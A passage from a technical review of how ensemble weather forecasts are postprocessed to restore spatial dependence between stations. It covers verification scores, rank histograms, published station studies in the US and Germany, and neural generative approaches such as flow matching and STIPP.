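Spatial NGR and spatial BMA avoid the problem because their covariance matrices follow from formulas. For ECC, Feldmann and colleagues added 0.00001 to each variance, which stabilises the arithmetic but barely improves the estimate. Lakatos had 50 fields for as many as 129 stations and used a regularised score. This score estimates the inverse covariance matrix with the graphical lasso, which shrinks weak links between stations and sets many of them to zero. Lakatos applied the same degree of shrinkage to every method, so none gained from separate tuning.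 But the regularised score measures a simplified version of each forecast, and it depends on how much shrinkage the researcher chooses.

### Joint rank histograms

A score combines all faults into one number, so it does not show whether the correlation is too weak or too strong. A rank histogram can show this, but it requires ordering the fields, and fields have no natural order from lowest to highest. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, describe the general solution. A pre-rank function turns each simulated field and the observed field into a single number, and the forecaster ranks these numbers as in an ordinary histogram. If the observation behaves like one more simulated field, the histogram is flat.

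The most direct extension of the rank histogram counts how many fields are at or below a given field at every site. With many sites, hardly any field is below another everywhere, so nearly all fields tie. Breaking the ties at random then gives a flat histogram even for a poor forecast.

Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, proposed two alternatives that work for many sites. The average rank is the mean of a field's ranks at the separate sites. Band depth measures how central the field is:

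band depth = (1/n) Σ (M + 1 − rⱼ)(rⱼ − 1)

where M is the number of simulated fields and rⱼ is the field's rank at site j among the M + 1 values. Each term is zero for the lowest and highest values and largest in the middle.

An older method uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines that connects a set of points. Each field is a point with one coordinate per site. The forecaster leaves out one field at a time and measures the tree that connects the others. Leaving out an outlying field makes the tree short.

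Suppose ECC has produced the fields (3, −1), (7, 4) and (5, 1.5) for sites A and B, and the observations are 2.5 and 4.5 °C:

| | Ranks at A and B | Average rank | Band depth | Length of tree without this field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation (2.5, 4.5) | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Field 1 (3, −1) | 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 7.1 |
| Field 2 (7, 4) | 4 and 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 7.1 |
| Field 3 (5, 1.5) | 3 and 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 10.1 |

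The observation was unusually cold at A and unusually warm at B, a combination that appeared in none of the fields. Its average rank is still in the middle, tied with field 3, because the two extremes cancel. It is the most outlying of the four by both band depth and the tree.

Over many days, the histogram of the observed field's band depth rank is U-shaped if the simulated fields have too little correlation between sites, and hump-shaped if they have too much. With too little correlation, each simulated field is high at some sites and low at others, so their band depths are all similar and moderate. The real errors are more alike across the region, so the observed field is either near the middle or far from it almost everywhere, and has the highest or lowest band depth too often.

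Faults in the marginals produce different shapes. Marginals that are too wide give too many high ranks, while those that are too narrow or biased give too many low ones. The average-rank histogram has a U shape both when the marginals are too narrow and when the correlation is too weak, because in either case the forecast understates the uncertainty in the region's overall temperature. Comparing the two histograms can distinguish these causes.

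Allen and colleagues recommend several simple pre-rank functions, each measuring one property of the field. One is the average over sites. In the ten-station example with σ = 2 °C and ρ = 0.6, a forecast that treats the stations as independent gives their average a standard deviation of 0.63 °C, while the true value is 1.60 °C. The observed average would fall outside the forecast's central 90% interval on 52% of days, so the rank histogram would be strongly U-shaped.

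Another is the variance among the sites in a single field. If all ten stations have the same predictive mean, the independent fields have an average variance of 3.6, compared with 1.44 for real fields. The observation would usually rank low, so the histogram would pile up on the left.

A forecast can pass one calibration check and fail another. In Lakatos's wind-speed tests, a different method had the flattest histogram under each of four rankings, which used the average rank, band depth, an energy-score pre-rank and a dependence pre-rank. Lakatos measured flatness with the reliability index, which adds up the absolute gaps between the observed share of each rank and the share expected under calibration. With 50 fields and about 270 days, even a perfectly calibrated forecast would average around 0.34 by chance, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

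To test whether a histogram is flat, Allen and colleagues recommend e-values, which measure the evidence against calibration as it accumulates. Classical tests require a fixed period, and repeating them every day until one rejects calibration would produce too many false alarms. With e-values, a weather service can check each day and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

### Scoring a regional minimum or average

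When users care about one quantity, such as the coldest temperature along a road, the forecaster can compute it in each simulated field and score the resulting distribution with the ordinary CRPS.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) describes two principles for constructing proper scores for joint forecasts. A transformation turns the field into a simpler quantity, such as its minimum, and a proper score for that quantity is also proper for the joint forecast. If the observed field follows the distribution G, its minimum follows the distribution of minima under G, so no other forecast has a better expected score than G. Aggregation adds up several proper scores with non-negative weights, and the sum is also proper. The variogram score uses both principles. It takes the absolute difference between the values at each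 pair of locations, raised to the power p, scores the forecast's expected value of this quantity by its squared error, and adds up the scores for all pairs.

Scores of this kind can be very sensitive to dependence. The table shows how much the expected scores rise in the ten-station example when the forecaster ignores the correlation of 0.6. The figure for the minimum is calculated as if the minimum were normally distributed.

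| | Increase in expected score |
|---|---|
| CRPS at one station | 0% |
| Energy score for all ten stations | 2.5% |
| CRPS of the difference between two stations | 6% |
| CRPS of the regional average | 13% |
| CRPS of the regional minimum | 28% |

These percentages do not measure statistical power, but they show how much the forecast for each quantity deteriorates.

The usual score for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If each station has a 10% chance of frost and the true chance of frost somewhere is 36%, a forecast that treats the stations as independent gives 65% instead. Its expected Brier score is 0.230 + 0.29² = 0.315, which is 37% higher than the 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.230 expected for a forecast of 36%.

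Such a score is usually not strictly proper. A forecast can give the right distribution for the minimum and still be wrong about which station will be coldest. Feldmann and colleagues took the minimum from the simulated fields instead of fitting a separate postprocessing model to past minima. This keeps the forecast for the minimum consistent with the forecasts for the individual stations, and means that scoring it tests the joint forecast.

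A suitable transformation can also reduce the double penalty. In Skok and Pic's example, the highest value in the region is almost the same wherever the bump lies. The CRPS of that maximum would therefore be better for a forecast with a displaced bump than for one with no bump. This score suits a user who needs to know whether an extreme will occur somewhere in the region, but not one who needs to know where.

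## What did restoring spatial dependence change in tests on real stations?

Researchers have tested GOP, spatial BMA, spatial NGR and the reordering methods on station networks in the US Pacific Northwest and Germany. The table lists the four main studies, which all used forecasts for one or two days ahead.

| Study | Region and period | Stations | Days | Ensemble members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gel and colleagues | Pacific Northwest, January–June 2000 | 500–600 on a typical day | 102 | 1 |
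| Berrocal and colleagues | Pacific Northwest, 2004 | 761 on land and 196 at sea, on average | 245 | 8 |
| Feldmann and colleagues | Germany, 2011 | 514 | 346 | 20 |
| Lakatos | Germany, April–December 2016 | 129 for wind, 69 for temperature | up to 274 | 50 |

The evaluation ran from 5 January to 30 November, only 330 days, so the 346 German days probably include the first training period. The three later studies fitted BMA or NGR to the days before each forecast, as a weather service would, whereas the GOP study fitted and tested its model on the same months.

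### Coverage at single sites

Gel and colleagues checked GOP against 56,488 temperature observations. The 66.7% intervals contained 68.1% of them, and the 90% intervals contained 90.8%. GOP's five parameters were fitted to the same data, but so few parameters can hardly overfit that many observations, so the reuse probably improved these figures very little. It does mean that the test did not cover a new season or a new version of the weather model. The only forecast from outside the fitting period was for 12 January 2002, when the 90% intervals again contained 90.8% of the observations. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because errors at neighbouring stations tend to be correlated and one day provides far fewer than 500 independent checks.

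The 90% intervals had an average width of 9.4 °C. The researchers compared this with the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all observed temperatures, which was 28.3 °C. This benchmark is easy to beat because it pools temperatures from mountain stations in January with those from valley stations in June.

Coverage at single sites does not test the spatial part of GOP, since independent errors with the same variance would have given the same coverage. Gel and her co-authors assessed the spatial part visually. They simulated temperatures at the station locations, interpolated them to a map in the same way as the observations, and found that the simulated and observed maps looked alike.

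### The spatial pattern of whole fields

To test the spatial pattern directly, Berrocal and colleagues calculated the variogram of each day's observed temperatures in 300 distance bins and did the same for eight simulated fields. If the observed field behaves like a ninth simulated one, its variogram value in a given bin should fall within the range of the simulated values 77.8% of the time (7/9).

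| Coverage of 77.8% intervals | Land | Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 20.5% | 28.8% |
| Raw ensemble plus independent noise | 36.3% | 42.8% |
| BMA, sites sampled independently | 30.9% | 46.3% |
| GOP | 56.6% | 58.7% |
| Spatial BMA | 60.1% | 57.1% |

The noise in the second row has the variance of the nugget, which the weather model does not simulate.

Adding correlated errors to BMA nearly doubled the coverage on land, from 30.9% to 60.1%. GOP did about as well with a single ensemble member. However, coverage remained well below 77.8% with both methods. One possible reason is that the fitted correlation hardly changes from day to day, while the smoothness of real temperature fields varies with the weather.

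Minimum spanning tree histograms separated the two methods more clearly. Spatial BMA had the flattest histograms over land and ocean. GOP's histograms showed far too little spread and were even worse than those of BMA with independent sites. All of GOP's fields start from the same forecast, so they cannot represent days when the ensemble members disagree.

In Germany, Feldmann and colleagues used band depth histograms to assess all 514 stations together. BMA and NGR were fairly well calibrated at single sites, but poorly calibrated across all the stations when they treated the sites as independent. The histograms for spatial BMA and spatial NGR were much closer to flat, with a slight U shape that suggests the fitted correlations were somewhat too weak. The ECC histogram had a slight hump, which suggests correlations that were somewhat too strong.

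The pattern was different at seven stations in Saarland, a small state in the south-west. Spatial NGR with regional coefficients still appeared to have too little correlation, but the locally adaptive version appeared to have slightly too much over longer distances. These smaller differences are uncertain because, with 346 days and 21 possible ranks, each bar of a flat histogram has an expected count of about 16, and chance alone changes that count by about 4.

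### Average temperature in forecast zones

Berrocal and colleagues also forecast the average station temperature in each of the US National Weather Service's 44 zones in Washington state. Sampling the sites independently made the forecasts of these averages too narrow, as the formula for the variance of a mean predicts. Spatial BMA had the flattest rank histogram in almost every zone, and GOP performed almost identically. Yet spatial and independent BMA had about the same CRPS.

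The small size of the simulated ensembles helps explain this. To match the raw ensemble, each method produced only eight fields. Suppose that the errors of a zone average are normal, and that a forecast has the right mean but only 60% of the right standard deviation. Its 90% intervals then contain just 68% of observations. If we know the forecast distribution exactly, its expected CRPS is only 5% higher than that of a calibrated forecast. With eight random values and the ordinary sample formula, even this difference disappears:

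calibrated forecast: 0.564 + 0.564/8 = 0.635

forecast with 60% of the spread: 0.592 + 0.339/8 = 0.634

Both scores are in units of the true standard deviation. The last term in each line is the increase caused by the small sample, and it is larger for the wider forecast. A comparison based on eight fields can therefore miss a serious calibration error. Spatial BMA could have simulated thousands of fields with little computation, which would have reduced this increase.

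### The coldest point on a road

Ignoring dependence harms forecasts of a minimum more, because it makes them too cold as well as giving them the wrong spread. Two of the studies tested this on roads. Berrocal and colleagues used 13 stations where Interstate 90 crosses the Cascade Mountains, and Feldmann and colleagues used 11 along the A3 motorway between Frankfurt and Cologne. The second study also calculated the Brier score for frost at one or more of its stations, using days in January, February and November.

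| | CRPS, Interstate 90 | CRPS, A3 | Brier score for frost, A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.55 °C | 1.74 °C | 0.120 |
| BMA, independent sites | 2.76 °C | 1.08 °C | 0.121 |
| Spatial BMA | 1.54 °C | 0.86 °C | 0.079 |
| GOP | 1.53 °C | – | – |
| NGR, independent sites | – | 1.05 °C | 0.114 |
| Spatial NGR | – | 0.86 °C | 0.082 |
| ECC with NGR | – | 0.84 °C | 0.085 |

On Interstate 90, calibrating the sites separately made the forecast of the minimum much worse than not calibrating them. The rank histogram showed that the independent forecasts were systematically too cold. Modeling the errors as correlated removed most of this bias but only brought the CRPS back to the level of the raw ensemble. The raw ensemble was badly calibrated, however. Its lowest and highest forecasts of the minimum differed by an average of 2.8 °C, compared with 8.0 °C for spatial BMA. Berrocal and colleagues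 consider spatial BMA and GOP preferable for most users because both methods were much better calibrated.

This comparison again understates the skill of spatial BMA, because it uses only eight simulated fields. A range of 8.0 °C among eight normal values implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 °C, so the small sample adds roughly 2.8/(8√π) = 0.2 °C to the expected CRPS. With many simulated fields, spatial BMA would probably have scored around 1.3 °C. Enlarging the raw ensemble would have required running more weather models.

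The model grid points around the road's stations are on average 264 m higher than the stations, so the researchers warmed the forecasts by 0.65 °C for every 100 m of height difference. They applied the same correction to all the methods, so any local errors it left would have affected every row of the table.

On the A3, independent NGR was already much better than the raw ensemble, and adding spatial dependence lowered the CRPS by another 18%. Ignoring the dependence did less harm than on Interstate 90, partly because the forecasts were less uncertain. The cold bias in the minimum grows in proportion to the predictive standard deviation, which for BMA was about 1.8 °C in Germany, compared with 2.8 °C on land in the February 2004 example.

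For deciding whether to send out salt spreaders, calibrating the stations separately barely helped. The Brier score for frost was 0.120 for the raw ensemble, 0.114 for independent NGR and 0.082 for spatial NGR, so most of the improvement came from restoring the dependence between stations. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison covers at most 85 days on one road.

Feldmann and colleagues also tested locally adaptive NGR. With sites treated as independent, its CRPS for the A3 minimum was 0.96 °C, worse than the 0.86 °C of spatial NGR with ordinary regional coefficients. Combining local adaptation with a spatial error field gave the best result, 0.82 °C. For this forecast, modelling spatial dependence helped more than improving the marginals, but the two gains were largely additive.

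### Energy and Dawid-Sebastiani scores in Saarland

At the seven Saarland stations, Feldmann and colleagues scored the joint forecast itself.

| | Energy score | Dawid-Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 5.27 °C | 21,210.9 |
| NGR, independent sites | 3.59 °C | 20.7 |
| Spatial NGR | 3.57 °C | 16.9 |
| ECC with NGR | 3.69 °C | 1,112.9 |
| Locally adaptive NGR, independent sites | 3.28 °C | 17.4 |
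| Locally adaptive spatial NGR | 3.25 °C | 14.2 |
| ECC with locally adaptive NGR | 3.36 °C | 1,665.1 |

Adding spatial correlation to NGR lowered the energy score by only 0.6%. It also lowered the Dawid-Sebastiani score by 3.8 points. For a normal forecast, this score is minus twice the log of the probability density, plus a constant, so a 3.8-point drop means that the typical density at the observed temperatures was e^1.9, or about 6.7, times as high.

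Local adaptation, which changes the marginals, lowered the Dawid-Sebastiani score by 3.3 points, about as much as spatial correlation did. It lowered the energy score by 0.31 °C, about 15 times the 0.02 °C reduction from spatial correlation. Although spatial correlation barely changed the energy score, the A3 results show that it can matter a great deal to a user. The Saarland scores come without standard errors, so it is unclear whether the 0.02 °C difference is larger than chance would produce.

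ECC had a worse energy score than independent NGR, which Feldmann and colleagues explain by its smaller sample. ECC had 20 fields, while the forecasts with independent sites used 10,000 samples. For a calibrated forecast, using 20 random fields raises the expected energy score by 1/20, or about 0.18 °C here. ECC's equally spaced quantiles should raise it somewhat less. The gap between ECC and spatial NGR was 0.12 °C, so the difference in sample size could account for all of it, and ECC's dependence need not have been worse than none.

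Having only 20 fields also worsens the CRPS of the A3 minimum by about 5%, but modelling the dependence improved it by 18%. In Saarland, modelling the dependence improved the energy score by less than 1%, which was smaller than the loss from having only 20 fields. ECC also had the flattest histograms for the A3 minimum, which suggests that the ensemble's rank order suited this road well.

Sample size explains little of ECC's very poor Dawid-Sebastiani score. For seven stations, 20 random fields from a perfect normal forecast would score only about 4 points worse than the exact distribution, but ECC scored more than 1,000 points worse than spatial NGR. The main cause is probably that the raw ensemble's members often ranked in nearly the same order at neighbouring stations. ECC then treats some differences between stations as almost certain, and the score penalises ordinary errors in those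 differences very heavily.

### Reordering methods on German data from 2016

Lakatos compared a larger set of methods on 50-member European ensemble forecasts two days ahead. NGR with regional coefficients produced the marginal distributions, with a normal distribution cut off at zero for wind speed.

Calibration improved the CRPS by 13% for wind and 12% for temperature. To measure joint performance before any reordering, Lakatos built fields called EMOS-Q from 50 equally spaced quantiles of each marginal. Their energy score was 4% better than the raw ensemble's for wind and 3% better for temperature, but their variogram score was significantly worse for both. Lakatos takes this as a sign that separate calibration does not preserve spatial dependence.

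Among the existing methods, the minimum-divergence Schaake shuffle had the best energy and variogram scores for both wind and temperature, and the similarity-based shuffle came closest. For wind, the next best by energy score were, in order, COBASE with a Gaussian copula, ECC with quantiles, ECC with random draws, the ordinary Schaake shuffle, the Gaussian copula with random draws, and dual ECC. For temperature, the ordinary Schaake shuffle was one of the two worst of these methods on both scores.

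This test was demanding for the Gaussian copula, which had to estimate 8,256 correlations between 129 stations from 60 days of data. Spatial NGR would have described those correlations with two parameters, but Lakatos did not include it, so the study does not compare a fitted correlation function with the shuffles.

The new optimised templates beat the minimum-divergence shuffle by 1.1% to 2.0% on the energy score and by 5.5% to 8.0% on the variogram score, all statistically significant gains. The results were weaker on the regularised Dawid-Sebastiani score, which the search does not optimise. For wind, three of the six versions were significantly better than the shuffle. For temperature, none was significantly better, and the three versions without daily updates were significantly worse.

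Lakatos also fitted a single template to wind and temperature together at 24 stations. The template improved the energy score over the minimum-divergence shuffle, again the baseline, by up to 4.0% for spatial dependence and up to 1.2% for the dependence between wind and temperature. The shuffle was not the best existing method in this test, since ECC with quantiles had a 0.7% better energy score for spatial dependence.

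No method had the flattest histogram under all four rankings for either wind speed or temperature. For temperature, a template with daily updates gave the flattest histogram by average rank, the minimum-divergence shuffle by band depth, ECC with random draws by the energy-score pre-rank, and dual ECC by the dependence pre-rank. For wind speed, adding penalties for uneven histograms to the search made the average-rank histogram about 40% flatter but the energy-score histogram less flat.

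### Was the "independent" benchmark independent?

Lakatos describes EMOS-Q as a reference that assumes independence. But the formula orders its quantiles from lowest to highest at every station, and the description includes no shuffling, so fields built this way would be completely dependent.

The results support this reading. EMOS-Q was 9% worse than the minimum-divergence shuffle on the energy score for wind and 27% worse on the variogram score. In a separate check, Lakatos shuffled the quantiles at random at each station, which does produce independence. The optimised templates beat these random templates by only 1.1% on the energy score and 7.6% on the variogram score, and they beat the minimum-divergence shuffle by about the same amounts. So independent fields were about as good as the minimum-divergence shuffle, the best existing method, and much better than EMOS-Q.

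The regularised Dawid-Sebastiani score supports the same conclusion. For spatial dependence in the test with 24 stations, it was 1,831 for EMOS-Q and between 15 and 141 for all other methods. One would expect a score this high from fields that barely vary except by rising or falling together.

The poor variogram score of EMOS-Q thus probably results from pairing sorted quantiles, and is not evidence that independent sampling would do worse than the raw ensemble. Comparison with the random templates also shows that none of the existing methods clearly outperformed independence for wind. This may be because wind errors depend mostly on local conditions. Regional NGR coefficients may also have left permanent biases at individual stations, which make neighbouring errors look less alike. An optimised template could compensate for some of these biases by increasing the simulated differences between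 stations, so its better variogram score may partly reflect faults in the marginals.

### Simulations with a known correlation

The true dependence in real data is unknown, so Lerch, Baran and colleagues (2020) simulated both the weather and the ensemble in *Simulation-based comparison of multivariate ensemble post-processing methods*. In their main experiment, the observations were normally distributed at five sites, with a correlation of ρ₀ between neighbours, ρ₀² between sites two steps apart, and so on. The 50-member ensemble had the same correlation structure but its own correlation ρ, along with errors in its mean and variance. For each of 300 combinations of settings, they fitted NGR to 500 simulated days and tested the methods on 1,000 more, repeating this 100 times.

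ECC and the Schaake shuffle performed equally well when the ensemble's correlation was right. The Schaake shuffle did better when the correlation was wrong, by a margin that grew with the error, and it was never substantially worse than ECC. The Gaussian copula had a worse energy score than ECC unless the ensemble's correlation was far off, mainly because its random draws represented the marginals less well than quantiles do. Its variogram score was never worse than ECC's. Dual ECC was sometimes best and sometimes worst, depending on whether the ensemble's spread was too small or too large. Changing the number of members from 5 to 100 rarely altered the ranking.

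These conditions favoured the Schaake shuffle. The simulated observations had the same mean every day, and the ensemble contained no information about the day's weather, so past observations had exactly the same correlations as the forecast errors. In real weather, past observations are usually more strongly correlated than forecast errors.

Lerch and colleagues also report that EMOS-Q, which they too describe as assuming independence, sometimes had a better energy score than ECC. This happened when the ensemble's correlation was low and the true correlation was high. They explain that the ensemble then contains very little information about the dependence. But if the true correlation is 0.9, assuming 0 should be slightly worse than assuming 0.1. The result makes sense if EMOS-Q again paired sorted quantiles, because that produces complete dependence, which is closer to 0.9 than 0 or 0.1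 is.

### The same comparison with global forecasts

Lakatos and colleagues made a similar comparison using real forecasts from 2004 to 2014, with 4,160 stations for temperature, 4,388 for wind and 2,917 for rain. They studied dependence between lead times of one to ten days at the same station, so their results apply only indirectly to dependence between stations.

For temperature, the ordinary Schaake shuffle had a clearly worse energy score than ECC, and even the versions that select similar dates did not outperform ECC. For wind, the methods scored about the same. The ordinary shuffle drew its temperature templates from the preceding 720 days, which included every season. A template from summer is warm on all ten days and one from winter is cold on all ten, so mixing them makes the dependence between days too strong.

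The study's three "independent" forecasts had worse variogram scores than the raw ensemble for temperature and wind. Their average-rank histograms were hump-shaped. ECC used the same quantiles as one of these forecasts, but its histograms were U-shaped, so the marginals cannot explain the difference. Too little dependence would have produced a U shape, so the "independent" forecasts appear to have been strongly dependent too. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how much assuming independence harms a forecast.

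*A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* found a different ranking, in which the similarity-based shuffle had the best energy and variogram scores, followed by ECC and then the shuffle with random dates. Both studies found that choosing similar dates improved on random ones for temperature, but they disagree on whether it also beats ECC.

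## Can a neural network learn the joint distribution directly?

The methods described so far calibrate the forecast at each station separately and add the dependence between stations afterwards. A generative neural network does both in one step. It takes the weather model's forecast and a few random numbers, and outputs the values at all the stations together. Each new draw of the random numbers gives another possible field.

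### Training on several fields per forecast

Spatial NGR correlates the errors by giving each station its own weighted sum of the same random numbers, with weights calculated from a correlation function. A network learns its weights from data, and their effect can change with the day's forecast, so the errors could, for example, be more strongly correlated on a windy night than on a calm one. The network can also combine the random numbers nonlinearly, so the errors need not be normally distributed.

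To train the network, researchers take a past forecast, draw several sets of random numbers and generate a field from each. They score these fields together against the observations, adjust the network's weights slightly to lower the score, and repeat this for thousands of forecasts. *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* uses ten random numbers per field and trains the network with the energy score, computed from 50 fields per forecast.

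They tested it on two-day forecasts from a 50-member European ensemble, with eight years of training data and 2016 as the test year. They repeatedly picked one German station and its 4, 9 or 19 nearest neighbours, from 419 stations for temperature and 198 for wind speed, and trained networks for that group. The two-step baselines combined ECC or a Gaussian copula with a single-site method, either NGR with separate coefficients for each station or a distributional regression network (DRN). A DRN outputs a mean and standard deviation for one station and can use many predictors, such as cloud cover and humidity. The table gives average scores for groups of ten stations.

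| | Temperature, energy score | Temperature, variogram score | Wind, energy score | Wind, variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 4.22 | 39.0 | 3.67 | 39.7 |
| NGR with ECC | 3.37 | 22.6 | 2.55 | 20.2 |
| NGR with Gaussian copula | 3.37 | 21.0 | 2.53 | 19.0 |
| DRN with ECC | 2.91 | 19.5 | 2.31 | 18.0 |
| DRN with Gaussian copula | 2.90 | 18.0 | 2.30 | 16.9 |
| Generative network | 2.91 | 16.9 | 2.16 | 15.4 |

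Most of the generative network's advantage over NGR came from the extra predictors, which DRN also used. Without them, the generative network still beat both NGR versions but not the DRN versions.

The temperature results suggest that it also modelled the dependence better. Its variogram score was 6% lower than that of DRN with a Gaussian copula, even though its single-site forecasts were slightly worse, with a CRPS of 0.79 °C against 0.76 °C. The energy score for wind is weaker evidence. In groups of five stations, the energy score and the CRPS were both 7% lower than DRN's, so better marginals could account for the whole gain.

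### A graph network with two scores in its loss

*A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing* (Lakatos, 2025) represents the stations as a graph, linking those less than 50 or 100 km apart. Each layer of the network combines a station's data with the average of its neighbours' data. The network has no random input and outputs a fixed number of values per station. The first values at all stations form the first field, the second values form the second, and so on. Producing more fields would require training a new network.

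The loss is a weighted sum of the energy score and the variogram score, with the variogram score rescaled to a similar size. Lakatos gave the variogram score a weight of 0.1 for solar irradiance at 18 stations in northern Chile and 0.7 for visibility at 30 stations in Central Europe.

For irradiance, the best two-step methods used a single-site neural network followed by ECC or the Schaake shuffle. The graph network had a significantly better energy score at 23 of 26 daytime lead times and a better variogram score at 20. Its average variogram score was about 5% better than the Schaake shuffle's. For visibility, the graph network was about 2% better than the best two-step methods on both scores.

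To isolate the effect of the dependence structure, Lakatos arranged the single-site network's irradiance values in the graph network's rank order. This improved the variogram score by only about 1% over the Schaake shuffle, so most of the 5% improvement came from elsewhere, probably the marginals. The graph network also has an advantage because its loss includes the two scores used to rank the methods.

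### Flow matching

Landry, Monteleoni and Charantonis (2025), in *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching*, turn a map of random noise into a forecast in small steps. To make a training example, they take the error map of a past forecast (observations minus the ensemble mean, suitably scaled) and a map of independent standard normal values, and mix the two in proportions s and 1 − s. The network receives this mixture, the value of s and the weather forecast, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real errors. If a station has a noise value of −0.5 and a real error of 1.5, the mixture at s = 0.25 is 0.75(−0.5) + 0.25(1.5) = 0, and the direction is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. Many pairs of maps could produce the same mixture, so the network learns the average direction. To make a forecast, they draw a new noise map and update it in sixteen steps.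 At each step, the network predicts a new direction from the current map, and they add a sixteenth of that direction to the map. The direction at one station depends on the current values at all the others, which is how the errors become correlated.

The method was tested on temperature and wind gusts at 122 stations in western Europe, up to five days ahead. The local variogram score covers each station's neighbourhood of five stations.

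| | Temperature, energy score | Temperature, local variogram score | Gusts, energy score | Gusts, local variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN with ECC | 11.14 | 1.78 | 14.83 | 2.21 |
| Quantile network with ECC | 10.92 | 1.19 | 14.67 | 1.75 |
| Member-by-member network | 10.80 | 0.93 | 14.49 | 1.65 |
| Energy-score generative network | 10.83 | 1.28 | 14.48 | 1.83 |
| Flow matching | 10.55 | 0.81 | 14.30 | 1.44 |

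Flow matching was best throughout. Its variogram scores were 13% lower than those of the next best method, a simple member-by-member correction in which a neural network supplies the parameters. Flow matching also had the best CRPS at single sites, although its ensembles had too little spread at short lead times.

The energy-score generative network is a modified version of the German one, so its weak variogram scores may not be typical of the original. The original uses the same ten random numbers for the whole group of stations, but Landry and colleagues describe a network that processes one station at a time, with a noise vector for each. If they drew these vectors independently, the errors at different stations would be independent. The model's maps had too little large-scale variation, which is consistent with independent draws.

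### STIPP: hourly forecasts for the French Alps

*STIPP* (Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues, 2026), short for space-time in situ postprocessing, extends joint forecasting to time as well as space. Its network needs only one weather model run instead of an ensemble. The inputs are that run's output at six-hour intervals up to 42 hours ahead, the last six hours of observations at 122 Alpine stations, and 32 random numbers. From these, the network produces hourly temperature, humidity, wind speed and rainfall at every station, so one simulated field contains 122 × 42 × 4 = 20,496 values.

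The researchers trained the main version with an energy score computed over the 42 hourly values for each station and quantity, then averaged. This loss depends on how errors are correlated across hours, but not across stations. A second version used the CRPS, which scores each station and hour separately. A third version predicted each hour independently. The baseline was a network that predicts quantiles at each station and hour, followed by a Schaake shuffle using observations from the same time of year. All methods produced 16 fields per forecast for the 2024 test period. The energy score in the table covers all stations at one hour, and the variogram score covers groups of five neighbouring stations.

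| | Schaake shuffle | STIPP | STIPP trained on the CRPS | STIPP, hours separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CRPS** | | | | |
| Temperature | 1.27 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Humidity | 7.48 | 4.74 | 4.75 | 4.91 |
| Wind | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Rainfall | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Energy score** | | | | |
| Temperature | 17.75 | 10.70 | 10.80 | 11.20 |
| Humidity | 104.91 | 69.18 | 69.75 | 72.65 |
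| Wind | 12.75 | 9.46 | 9.52 | 9.81 |
| Rainfall | 3.56 | 2.81 | 2.92 | 2.95 |
| **Variogram score** | | | | |
| Temperature | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Humidity | 2.55 | 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.68 |
| Wind | 2.92 | 2.33 | 2.47 | 2.56 |
| Rainfall | 2.71 | 2.03 | 2.07 | 2.07 |

STIPP's energy score and CRPS for temperature were both 40% lower than the Schaake shuffle's, and the two reductions were also nearly equal for the other quantities. Much of the gain therefore reflects better forecasts at single sites, and the comparison provides little evidence about whether the network's spatial dependence is better than the shuffle's.

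Training on the energy score instead of the CRPS improved the spatial energy score by less than 1% for temperature, humidity and wind, and by 4% for rainfall. The difference over time was easier to see. In a rainfall forecast for Zermatt, the CRPS-trained version produced smooth curves that stayed in nearly the same order from hour to hour, more like quantiles than possible sequences of weather. The curves from the version trained on the energy score were more varied, but they still changed too little from one hour to the next, especially for wind and rainfall.

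### Why does training on one-site scores work at all?

The Zermatt curves are what one might expect from the CRPS, since reordering the values at any one hour or site leaves it unchanged. Yet some global weather models trained on the CRPS produce coherent fields. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, Google DeepMind's FGN, and compares it with GenCast, an earlier model trained on the joint distribution. FGN improved the CRPS by 6.5% at single grid points and by 8.7% for averages over regions 120 to 3,828 km across. The second figure depends on how values at different grid points are related, which FGN's training score did not measure directly.

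Their proposed explanation is how randomness enters the network. At each step, FGN generates all 87 million output values from 32 random numbers, which are the same at every location. Suppose a simpler network used a single random number z, and its outputs at two sites were μ₁ + σ₁z and μ₂ + σ₂z. Their correlation would be 1. Changing the second output to μ₂ − σ₂z would make the correlation −1, and giving the second site its own random number would make it 0. The CRPS is the same in all three cases, but a network with one random number and linear outputs can't produce the uncorrelated case. With 32 random numbers and linear outputs, at most 32 sites can have mutually uncorrelated errors.

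This rules out full independence among the sites, but it does not ensure that the dependence is right. Suppose 64 sites in a row share 32 random numbers, with sites 1 and 33 using the first, sites 2 and 34 the second, and so on. Every marginal can be correct, yet neighbours are independent and sites 32 places apart are completely dependent. A nonlinear network could even turn one random number into many uncorrelated errors.

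Alet and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee, but they speculate that, given this restriction and the network's design, modelling the dependence is the easiest way to get all the marginals right. FGN applies the same learned weights at every location, so places with similar weather should respond similarly to the random numbers. Separate models, one per location, could have an equally good CRPS but no spatial correlation.

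Training over several time steps indirectly constrains the correlation between sites. Suppose air from sites A and B mixes, so that the next temperature at B is the average of their current temperatures. The uncertainty of that average depends on how the errors at A and B are correlated, so the CRPS at the second step depends on the correlation at the first. But this cannot be the main explanation for FGN's skill, because a smaller version trained on single steps still beat GenCast on more than 90% of targets.

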